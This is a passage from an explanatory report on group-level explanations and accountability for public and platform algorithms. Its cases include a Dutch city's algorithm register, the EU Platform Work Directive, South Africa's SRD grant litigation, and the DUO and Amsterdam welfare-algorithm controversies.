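Several Dutch cities publish algorithm registers, which are online lists of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) compares an entry in one city's register with the unpublished assessment behind it. The researchers don't name the city, which listed 18 systems in use and two it had retired. They chose Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies eligibility rules that people have translated from the law into software, and it doesn't learn from data.

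Residents could learn from the entry which datasets Avola uses, which legal provisions it applies, how to complain and that a caseworker makes the final decision. For the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, the entry contained only a "Yes" to show that the city had completed each one. Residents couldn't tell who had taken part, when the city had done the assessments, what it had found or whether the findings still applied to the current version of the software.

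City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence in it that Avola violated anyone's rights, but they also found no error rate. Whoever completed the form answered a question about how the city measured mistakes by saying that they do happen, but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The assessment mentioned "legal tests" before launch without describing them. The form is meant to prompt discussion with a range of people, including citizens, but the city lacked the capacity to organise this.

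A claimants' organisation that obtained the full document through a freedom of information request would still not know how often Avola is wrong. "Marginal" could mean one wrongful refusal in 10,000 applications or one in 200. If the city handled 20,000 applications a year, that would mean either two people or 100 wrongly refused each year.

DWP's 2025 fairness assessment of its Universal Credit advances model shows that an authority can publish more, although the department published it about three years after it started using the model. A community would need both the rates and the rules behind them to judge how a system is likely to treat its members, but British claimants can see only the rates, and residents of the Dutch city can see only the rules.

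### Mapping what the register leaves out

De Troya and colleagues also tested whether people could use the register to work out how the whole system operates, including the staff and institutions around the software. The eight participants were four city employees, two people from municipal ombudsman offices, which handle residents' complaints about the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops.

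Each person received a large printed map of what the register showed, with a few additions from other public documents. They spent 40 minutes marking what was missing or unclear, then another 40 comparing notes. The researchers combined the six maps and analysed the result with a method from safety engineering. In this method, analysts first name the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits. They then draw who controls whom and what information flows back, look for points where someone could act wrongly or fail to act, and describe how that could lead to a loss.

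People in different jobs noticed different gaps. Civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the courts, and asked what happened to Avola's incident reports. City employees explained that the aldermen, the politicians who commission such systems, rely on the risk assessment results when deciding whether to approve a system. An assessment can therefore stop a deployment in this city, but the one the aldermen were relying on contained no error rate.

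A mistake could last for years. Suppose a resident's records are out of date and Avola wrongly finds the resident ineligible. The caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", and refuses the claim. The resident complains, and the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody collects the complaints, 30 residents could report the same fault to 30 caseworkers, each of whom would see one unusual case, and the developer would never hear that the software needed fixing.

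The researchers inferred this from documents and workshops and did not observe it. Residents can still ask the city whether anyone looks for patterns in complaints about Avola, a question the register alone would probably not have prompted.

No benefit claimants took part, so the study can't show what they would think of the register or the map. The ombudsman staff doubted it would mean much to claimants. One said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power", and that their work is about how a decision affects a person, not how the system fits together. De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers partly for intermediaries such as ombudsmen, journalists and civil society organisations, who would act much like the public advocates Judith Faßbender proposed. That seems realistic, provided the intermediaries also hear from the people they represent.

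### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Even a complete and public assessment covers only the effects its writers chose to look for. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that "impacts" are measurable stand-ins that assessors construct for harms, and that they can match those harms poorly. The benefits agency can easily count the days a check delays a payment. It would have much more trouble measuring the fear that stops some people from claiming at all, and those people don't appear in its records.

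Canada's four impact levels are based partly on how long a decision's impact lasts and whether it is reversible. A three-week delay in a payment might look brief and reversible to an official, because the claimant eventually gets the money. A claimant who lost their home because they couldn't pay the rent in the meantime would disagree. Rating decisions one at a time can also hide a burden on a group. Each check on a member of group A might be minor, but the 240 extra checks would still fall on the same community, perhaps year after year.

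Officials may also have a reason to prefer a lower rating, because a Canadian department avoids expert review at level I and higher-level approval below level III. This doesn't mean that officials cheat, but the people who decide borderline cases are the ones whose workload depends on the rating.

A fixed form does at least create a record that people can dispute. The Dutch form asked how the city measured errors, and the city's weak answer is now evidence that it did not measure them. De Troya and colleagues cite research suggesting that registers can also discipline the organisations that fill them in, because staff have to find out which algorithms they use and what the risks are.

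An impact assessment form works best as a record when the agency has to fill it in with claims that could turn out to be false. For example, if the agency predicts that it will flag about 8% of each group but then flags 20% of group A and 5% of group B, claimants can point to the difference and ask for an explanation. They can't do this if the agency writes only that "some claimants may experience delays", because nothing that happens later will contradict it.

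This reply is weaker when outsiders can't read the record. The Dutch researchers saw the answer about errors only because city staff cooperated, and an EU summary could easily leave such an answer out. A record also doesn't help much if it covers the wrong things. Claimants could improve the form by adding questions, such as how many people fell behind on rent while they waited for a check. The agency might record the answers without changing anything, but it could no longer claim to be unaware of the problems they showed.

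## Do groups have a legal right to an explanation?

An agency might know how often its system makes mistakes and still refuse to tell claimants. EU law gives people some rights to an explanation, but most cover one person's case at a time. The clearest exception is for people who work through apps.

### What one person can ask for

The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. These are mainly decisions that software makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. People can also give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

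Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain what part an AI system played in its decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even when an employee makes the final choice. The decision must significantly affect the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't apply where another EU law already gives the same right.

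Suppose the benefits agency were in the EU and its model counted as high-risk. A flagged claimant in group A might get nothing under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, because staff review every flag. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that staff review, but the agency might argue that a flag only starts a check and isn't a decision. Even if the claimant won that argument, the agency would explain only that claimant's case, probably by citing an irregular income. Neither law entitles the claimant to learn that the agency flags 20% of group A and 5% of group B.

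Acting together helps claimants only a little. They can share their explanations, and the GDPR lets them authorise a non-profit to complain on their behalf. But the 9,200 people the agency didn't flag have no adverse decision to ask about. They could request copies of their own data, but an organiser would have to find them and persuade enough of them to do it.

### What platforms must tell workers' representatives

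Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives these workers' representatives, such as trade unions, much more than the GDPR or Article 86 gives a group of claimants.

Article 9 requires a platform to give workers' representatives a detailed written account of its automated systems. For systems that make or support decisions about people's work, the account has to cover:

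- the kinds of decisions involved
- the kinds of data and the main factors the system considers, and how much each factor matters
- how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions
- the grounds for suspending an account or refusing to pay for work

Platforms must also describe what their monitoring systems track, why they track it and who receives the data. Representatives get all this before a platform starts using a system, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever they ask. Each worker gets a shorter version by their first working day and can request the detailed one.

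This could have helped the Eticas auditors, who couldn't find out how Cabify ranked its drivers. Under Article 9, a platform would have to name the main factors in such a ranking, so the drivers' representatives could learn whether absences count. The directive also requires member states to give the same protection to people hired through intermediaries, such as Spain's fleet companies.

Article 9 covers a system's rules but not its results. For example, a delivery app might offer its best shifts to 300 of its 1,000 riders, ranking them mainly by how many offers they accept. The riders' union could learn how the app ranks riders from the written account, but not that the app offers the best shifts to 10% of the 200 riders with young children and 35% of the other 800.

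Those two rates might be disclosed under Article 10, which requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how their systems' decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. Platforms must involve workers' representatives and send them information about the evaluation. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act to prevent it, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

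Together, Articles 9 and 10 could give riders both the rules and the rates, which neither DWP's claimants nor the residents of the Dutch city have. But Article 10 doesn't specify which groups to compare or which statistics to report. A platform could report that it "found no evidence of unequal treatment" after comparing only men and women. It may also lack the data for other comparisons, because Article 7 bans platforms from using these systems to infer traits such as ethnicity or disability. The ban protects workers, and a union could collect some of the missing data by surveying its members.

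### Challenging decisions and discussing changes

Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and talk to a contact person who has the authority to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account, platforms must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A human must decide whether to suspend or dismiss a worker.

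Workers can also ask for a review, and national law may allow a representative to ask on their behalf. The platform has two weeks to reply. It sends the reply to the worker, so a union looking for patterns has to collect the replies from its members.

If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future. The deadlines can conflict. Read literally, the text requires the platform to correct a decision within two weeks of making it, but a rider who asks for a review ten days after a suspension might not get a reply until day 24.

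Article 13 requires the platform to inform and consult representatives before it introduces a system or substantially changes one. The representatives can't veto the platform's plans, but they can bring in an expert of their choice when they need one to understand the proposal. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's expenses, as long as they are proportionate.

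An expert could make the information much more useful. Union officials might receive an accurate 60-page description of a dispatch system and still not know what to ask. The Austrian jobseekers had a similar problem with the explanation sheets. An expert could tell the officials to request the rates at which different groups get the best shifts. But member states may limit how often representatives can request an expert.

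### Why self-employed people's representatives get less

The directive calls people "platform workers" only if they have, or the law considers them to have, an employment relationship. Many people who work through apps are self-employed. Article 15 gives their representatives some of the same rights, but only for protecting personal data:

| | Representatives of employed workers | Representatives of self-employed people |
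|---|---|---|
| Detailed account of the systems | Yes | Yes |
| The platform's data protection impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Regular evaluation of the systems | Take part and receive information | Receive information |
| Requests for a review on someone's behalf | If national law allows | If national law allows, with an exception for some business users |
| Consultation before major changes | Yes | No |
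| Help from an expert | Yes, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers | No |

The European Union explains in the directive's recitals that data protection covers everyone, but EU law gives rights to consultation and to health and safety protection specifically to workers. It also acknowledges that these systems have a similar impact on self-employed people's data protection and earning opportunities. Self-employed riders therefore have fewer rights because of how EU law classifies them, though they may need an explanation just as much as workers do.

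A platform that treats its riders as self-employed may also avoid paying for an expert. If it has 100 office staff and 5,000 self-employed riders, it would seem to fall below the threshold of 250 workers.

The riders could argue that they are really employees. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, the directive presumes that they are, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Some of the best evidence of control may be in the software that assigns and scores their work, so riders might need information about the system to win the right to be consulted about it. The directive lets courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

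### How many countries have adopted these rules?

A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into national law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026, and Stawiska (2026) reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed it. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten others had finished public consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law.

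On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged countries to adopt the rules quickly and in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The four national laws are too new for anyone to know whether representatives will receive useful explanations or vague ones.

### How South African claimants got reasons in court

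Groups can also obtain explanations by suing. In May 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which now pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults under 60 with little or no income. Software checks each applicant against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and against bank records of how much money the person received that month. The checks follow fixed rules, so claimants could understand them without an expert in machine learning.

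The bank check counts every deposit as income, whatever it was for. If the deposits in a month total more than R624, the agency refuses that month's grant. Suppose a man with no income receives R650 from his brother and sends it on to his wife for food. Each account would show a R650 deposit, so the agency would refuse them both, although the household received R650 in total.

In 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement that organises working-class communities, challenged the rules. They sued partly in the public interest, so they didn't need to sign up every refused applicant. Many people also gave evidence about their own cases, and the government did not dispute that evidence.

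The government had to answer because the constitution gives people a right to social assistance if they can't support themselves. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) cited an earlier ruling about free water in Johannesburg. Under that ruling, a government whose social policy is challenged must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons. This is close to a right to a group-level explanation, although it comes from constitutional law rather than data protection law.

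The case revealed much that a refusal letter would not have contained. The parties agreed that the databases were unreliable because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The government conceded that appeals were too narrow because applicants couldn't submit new evidence. Neither side disputed that 10% to 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month.

The National Treasury said it wanted the bank check because no other method could verify people's means as reliably on such a large scale, and because ignoring gifts and loans could cost up to R60 billion a year. The judge found this estimate highly speculative, but claimants at least learned how the cost of the grant had influenced the rule.

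The claimants cited researchers who estimated that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers based this estimate on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, not on a count of actual mistakes.

Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the claimants cited a database error rate of 33% at the appeal and said that officials rejected 99% of appeals. A rejection rate that high is weak evidence that the first decisions were right, because an appeal is likely to repeat the original mistake when the appellant can't submit new evidence.

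When the government tightened the rules in April 2022 and made applications online-only, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The agency approved about 69% of applications both before and after, so approvals fell mainly because fewer people applied. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes a sharp fall in successful applications to the new digital process. The online form may have put many people off applying, but the same rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350.

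Twala ruled against the online-only process, the database checks and the bank check in January 2025, and held that only regular payments count as income. He concluded that the government was using the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. The government said the checks were meant to prevent fraud and waste. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) notes that the ruling also required officials to accept new evidence in appeals.

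The government appealed. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the Treasury's warning that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. It also reports that the appeal judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). By then, the claimants had received the government's reasons but were still waiting for a final judgment more than three years after the case began.

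Even a long case left some questions unanswered. Judge Twala complained that the government never explained how it chose a R20 increase in the grant, or what it was doing about missed payments. The judgment also doesn't show how many people each check wrongly excluded, or whether it affected some groups more than others. The Treasury argued that if the case had been brought as a formal review of the regulations, the government could have produced the full record behind them. Twala replied that the government had already had plenty of opportunity to explain itself.

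### Could someone ask on the public's behalf?

Most people can't rely on a union or wait years for a court. One option is the public advocate that Judith Faßbender proposed in her essay for HIIG. An existing organisation would take on this role and could also train people to understand a system. She would bar companies and government bodies from giving this training, because they have their own interests in how people see the systems they build or use.

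*A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Anna Lenhart, proposes that the US government recruit and train people to represent those subject to AI decisions. Lenhart models this on the Food and Drug Administration's programme for patient representatives, in which patients take part in decisions about drugs, including how to design a trial, which results to measure and what information to put on the label.

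Lenhart wants the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing to test a similar programme for AI systems that affect people's jobs, housing or bail. Representatives would take part while the government was still deciding what to buy. A claimant on such a panel could ask a supplier how many honest people its fraud model would flag. Lenhart also suggests that representatives help write technical standards. She warns of "participation washing", in which an institution invites people to take part but gives them no real influence.

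Faßbender's advocates would be independent, but her essay does not propose giving them legal power to demand information. Lenhart's representatives would take part in the government's process, though the government would presumably choose them. A claimants' organisation might reasonably object if the agency that wanted a fraud model also picked the claimants who would question it.

### What if the information is a trade secret?

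Companies often argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse an individual's GDPR request just by making this claim. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Platform Work Directive avoids part of the problem by requiring platforms to disclose the main factors in their decisions and the importance of each, but not the code. A rider can learn that accepting offers counts for more than punctuality without learning how to rebuild the software. In a court dispute, the judge can order a platform to disclose secrets and can restrict who sees them.

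A public advocate would need a similar power, perhaps under a duty of confidentiality. Lenhart's representatives could get answers more easily, because a government can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer their questions. But if representatives promise to keep the answers secret, the community may still get no explanation. A union official might know why the app ranks parents lower but be unable to tell them. Confidentiality would do less harm if it covered the exact formula but not the rates for each group.

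### Who speaks for people who aren't organised?

Where platform workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly about major changes, but they don't get a consultation or an expert. Article 20 could help them organise, because it requires platforms to give people a private way to contact each other and bans platforms from monitoring what they say. *League of Legends* players had no such protection when Riot closed the forum where they discussed its penalties.

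Benefit claimants rarely have a shared app or workplace. The South African case shows that an organisation can sue for people who never joined it, but somebody still had to notice the problem and find the money and lawyers. Faßbender's proposal has the same weakness, since a charity can choose which groups to help and might overlook unpopular ones, such as people with criminal records.

Lenhart's programme could recruit people who don't belong to any organisation, but it would work best for groups whose members know they are in them. The Food and Drug Administration can look for patients with a particular diagnosis, but people whom a model groups by their scrolling behaviour wouldn't know to apply. An agency could instead invite a random sample of everyone its system scored, including those it didn't flag. This would reach people whom both charities and advertisements would miss.

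### What if members of a group want different things?

Suppose a delivery app plans to give less weight to whether riders accept long trips. Cyclists would probably get more of the best shifts, and riders with motorbikes would get fewer. A union that represents both groups can pass the same information to everyone, but it has to decide what to say when the platform consults it.

The South African grant could create a harder conflict, between current recipients and people who are excluded. In 2024–25, the budget was R33.6 billion, enough for about eight million people, while the government estimated that 18.3 million had incomes low enough to qualify. Dividing the same budget among all of them would have given each person about R153 a month instead of R370. The claimants argued for a larger budget, which would avoid this conflict, but a representative who had to work within a fixed budget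 would have had to choose between the two groups' interests.

Professional bodies raise a similar problem. One of Faßbender's examples of a public advocate is the German medical association, which could teach radiologists about the limits of software that reads scans. The association knows a great deal about radiology, but doctors and patients might disagree about who should be responsible when the software misses a tumour, so patients would need their own advocate.

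It would help to appoint several representatives, publish their disagreements, and let members check what their representatives say. The Platform Work Directive allows such checks by letting any worker request the same detailed account of the system that the union receives. A motorbike rider who suspects that the union favours cyclists can read how the app weighs long trips before deciding whether to object.

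## Does community input change the systems?

A union or claimants' organisation that knows both the rates and the rules still has to get somebody to change the system. The path from explanation to correction has six steps, shown here for the benefits agency:

1. The group learns of a pattern. Claimants find out that the agency flags 20% of group A and 5% of group B.
2. It states a claim, such as "seasonal work is not a sign of fraud, so stop counting irregular income".
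3. The claim reaches someone with the power to change the system.
4. That person answers it and gives reasons.
5. The agency changes the system or stops using it.
6. Someone checks that the change worked, and checks again whenever the agency retrains the model.

A group-level explanation helps mainly with the first two steps. If a claim has an 80% chance of getting past each of the six steps, it has about a 26% chance of getting past them all. An explanation that made the first step certain would raise that only to about 33%. Real chances aren't equal or independent, but a good explanation may still achieve little if claims often fail at later steps.

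### What officials wrote down in three American cases

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (October 2026), Pandey and Saxena examined the middle of this path by analysing 22 documents, mostly official contracts, policies, evaluations and reports, about surveillance or risk scoring in three American places. For each document, they noted whether affected people speak in it, which words describe their contribution, how officials justify the decision, where the community appears, and which known objections are missing.

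Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool to score a family's risk of maltreatment when someone calls the child welfare hotline. The county's FAQ describes community engagement as a priority and mentions six project meetings. But the outside stakeholders named in a separate evaluation were professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists families scored by the tool as participants.

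At the meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families. Affected families raised a more basic objection with researchers, that such tools treat poverty as a sign of maltreatment. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered or rejected that objection, so it seems to have failed at the third step.

In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition reached the decision-makers. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and used it with Project Green Light, a camera programme. When the contract came up for renewal in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime want every available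 tool, and the council extended the contract.

Pandey and Saxena argue that this exchange turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another. A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, but it exempts emergencies, which the police define. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. Pandey and Saxena consider repeated failure to respond a harm in itself, because it wears down people's ability to act politically.

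In what has been called the "legibility trap", an institution that has to show it consulted people decides in advance what to record, such as attendance or comments sorted by theme. Suppose 60 claimants attend a meeting about the benefits agency's model. Forty say the agency shouldn't score claimants at all, 15 want clearer letters and five want longer deadlines. If the official form has headings only for "communication" and "timing", the agency will record only the 20 comments about letters and deadlines. It can act on all 20 and truthfully announce that it accepted every recorded suggestion. More careful note-taking won't help unless somebody adds a heading for people who don't want the system.

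### Why did Oakland do better?

Oakland, California, set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after residents organised against a planned surveillance centre. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council can approve a technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions for Oakland's partial escape from the trap:

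- The law allowed the city to refuse a technology before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, so residents didn't have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

The commission only partly escaped this problem. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission requested, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them.

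A later dispute shows that the commission can make the council consider its objections, but only the council can reject a plan. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a plan for 290 cameras, made by the company Flock Safety, that read number plates. The council approved the plan 7–1 in December, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The council did add limits on sharing data outside California and required five independent audits over two years.

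By August 2026 the city still hadn't signed the contract. A local reporter interviewed in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) didn't know why, but suspected that the police were using the cameras under an older agreement. Residents could at least learn from the ordinance's annual report that the cameras had recorded number plates about 638 million times in 2025 and that dozens of other agencies could search the records.

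San Diego's annual surveillance review led the city to end its use of Flock cameras. The council had voted in mid-2026 to keep them, but on 12 November news broke that police had allegedly used them to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. The council brought the review forward from December, and on 16 November it voted unanimously to end the programme. The mayor, who had supported the cameras, promised not to veto the decision, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS news report republished by PANA, a local advocacy group.

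The review gave the council a ready way to act on the misuse within days, although it didn't uncover the misuse. Opposition had also been growing for months. A civil liberties group had sued the city in September, and one councillor withdrew his support in October because residents feared that immigration officers were using the cameras.

### What can't documents prove?

Official documents are good evidence of what an institution chose to write down, but they can't show what officials discussed privately or whether they considered an objection and rejected it for an unrecorded reason. Interviews could help, though officials might remember themselves as more open-minded than they were.

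Some of the evidence is also too weak for the argument. To show that officials left out an objection, a researcher needs an independent record that somebody raised it. Pandey and Saxena say they included a community document for each case, but none of the eight documents they list for Allegheny is a community document. They rely instead on research with families published in 2019. Five of the eight documents date from 2018 or earlier, so the absence of that research from those five isn't evidence that officials left it out. In Detroit, the main source for the council meeting is a radio station's news report, which quotes Petty directly but can't show how the council's own minutes treated her testimony.

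Three cases also can't establish that the four conditions caused Oakland's better result. Oakland had experienced activists with legal expertise, who might have won concessions even under weaker rules. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge this history and reply that they chose the cases because they differed, not to represent the whole country. They also say that their argument would be refuted by a public AI system that a community held to account through good co-design alone, without outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed.

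### How often can people shape a system at all?

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 80 participatory AI projects. Most were consultative, meaning that designers asked people for their preferences and then made the decisions themselves. Every project let people influence the user interface, for example by helping to design explanations of the system's outputs. Only eight let them influence the type of model, the facts it used, its goal or the threshold for a decision, and only three involved the community from start to finish. At the benefits agency, a typical project might have let claimants improve the wording of "irregular income" but not question its use.

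*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 projects, looks more encouraging. It classed 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance. People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57). They rarely took part in training the model (16) or developing it (9). Six projects were participatory audits, and in three the community and the institution governed the system together.

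The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excludes many purely consultative projects. The searches were mainly in English and German, and Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. The collection also records where people could have influence, but not whether they changed a system.

### How institutions resist

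Many people never get a consultation, or give up on it and challenge the institution directly. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 such challenges and found six common responses:

| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied hiring software and that employers made the decisions | A court rejected the argument, but the case is unresolved |
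| Deny or play down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people got more hours of home care, when nearly half got far fewer | The state eventually abandoned the algorithm |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it | A court rejected the argument |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | The government withdrew it the same year |
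| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret | Claimants argued that they had no fair way to challenge cuts, and won a settlement |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed against a fine | Unresolved |

Challengers tended to win quickly when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and that institution had an easy alternative. In 2020, British students could see the grades the algorithm had given them, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Publicity and a strong coalition helped, but they couldn't make up for the lack of an alternative or a court that lacked power over the company.

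In the Idaho case, a claim succeeded at the fourth step and then stalled at the fifth. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace its formula, but the state still hadn't fully done so by 2026. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to plan for enforcement as a separate stage. They studied only challenges that left a public record, so their cases can't show how often people who complain make any progress.

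### How Dutch students got their money back

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who don't live with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used an algorithm with simple fixed rules to choose whose address inspectors should check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the algorithm gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. It scored more than 350,000 people. The rules did not include ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get high scores.

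Nobody publicly identified the pattern for over ten years. Then, in June 2023, journalists asked 32 lawyers about 376 students whom DUO had accused of lying about their address, according to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports that 97% of the students in the cases that went to court had a migration background.

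Like the benefits agency's 800 letters, these cases left out everyone the system did not flag, but that mattered less here because far fewer than 97% of Dutch students have a migration background. Students who hired lawyers may not have been typical, so the 97% figure was a strong reason to investigate but not a measure of how the algorithm treated people.

DUO first said that origin played no role because the algorithm didn't include it, according to Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*. Origin was not an input, but outcomes still differed by origin. DUO also refused to reveal exactly how the algorithm worked. But it stopped using the risk profile that same month, and its own later research found that the link between type of education and misuse of the grant was too weak to justify the rule based on it.

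The government apologised in 2024 after the consultancy PwC confirmed the journalists' findings. Until then, researchers had used surnames to guess who had a migration background. Statistics Netherlands then gave the foundation Algorithm Audit real figures, and the disparity was slightly worse than expected, according to the university news site Ad Valvas.

Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without those figures. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters and looks for one that the algorithm flags unusually often. It found a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents. This was a useful warning, but DUO's own rules already used most of these traits, and only the national statistics confirmed whom the rules affected.

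The claim also gained legal force on 29 October 2024, when a Dutch court held that DUO couldn't use its evidence against one student because it had obtained the evidence through indirect discrimination (a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage). The minister reported the ruling to parliament in DUO's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. Other students could make the same argument, whether or not they had told the truth about their address. In November the government announced refunds for about 10,000 people and set aside €61 million.

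A later scheme adds €2,000 for each of them and €500 for each of another 12,000 students whom inspectors visited but did not penalise. It has a budget of €80 million, half of it for administration, and may run until 2030. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives* reports that the checks had recovered only €13.2 million in grants and €7.4 million in fines. The government has set aside almost seven times as much to undo the checks.

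DUO now chooses students at random, and confirmed that 244 of the first 356 lived at their registered address. Random selection should stop the agency from singling out one group at the start, and it shows how common misuse is among students in general. But the discrimination had grown worse at every stage, so someone also needs to compare how inspectors treat different groups during home visits and how often DUO penalises each group afterwards.

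Several things led to the change. Lawyers had enough cases to see a pattern, the national statistics office could measure it, a court could exclude the evidence, and DUO could easily switch to random checks. Members of parliament were also alert to discrimination after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits. Consultation played little part. Most of the students had no organisation of their own, and the evidence about them as a group came from journalists and auditors.

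### Why Amsterdam stopped its welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 pieces of data to decide which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. In late 2021, the developers consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, and explained the model, its inputs and their analysis of bias. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam describes what happened next.

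In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected that the model treated facts such as year of birth as signs of risk, that it used too much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. The developers removed variables that might discriminate, took more care over personal data and went ahead with a pilot in April 2023.

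This closely resembles the legibility trap. The developers could act on an objection to a variable, but they treated calls to stop as a list of improvements. The participants did change the model, though not in the way they had asked for, and the city still concluded in its account that they had a meaningful role.

The pilot seemed to produce fewer false alarms than the old method, but the city couldn't determine whether the model discriminated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) states more firmly that some biases remained, including one against women. An outside researcher also advised the city to stop. In November 2023 the alderman in charge ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April.

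Amsterdam probably ended the project mainly because the city had to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, so an inconclusive result was enough to stop it. Without that condition, officials could have continued until somebody proved harm. Oakland's ordinance likewise puts the burden of proof on the agency. Amsterdam also tested the model before adopting it permanently, which made it easier to abandon.

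It's harder to tell how much the Participation Council contributed. The alderman acted 20 months after the council's advice and with new evidence, but for a reason the council had already given. The case shows that elected officials can stop a system without an outside body forcing them to. It isn't quite the counterexample that Pandey and Saxena asked for, though, because the model never got past its pilot.

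### Could a ledger and a duty to reply help?

In both Amsterdam and Detroit, people outside government could see that somebody had objected but had trouble tracing what the objection achieved. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a permanent record that links each contribution to a change in the system and a test that anyone authorised can repeat. The benefits agency might use it like this:

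1. A claimants' organisation reports that the model flags harvest workers because their income is irregular. The ledger records the report, who may use it and whether the organisation gets paid.
2. The agency stops counting gaps between harvests and links that change to the report.
3. They agree on a test. On a fixed set of past claims, the model must not flag group A more than 1.5 times as often as group B.
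4. A year later the agency retrains the model, and the ratio rises to three. The test fails.
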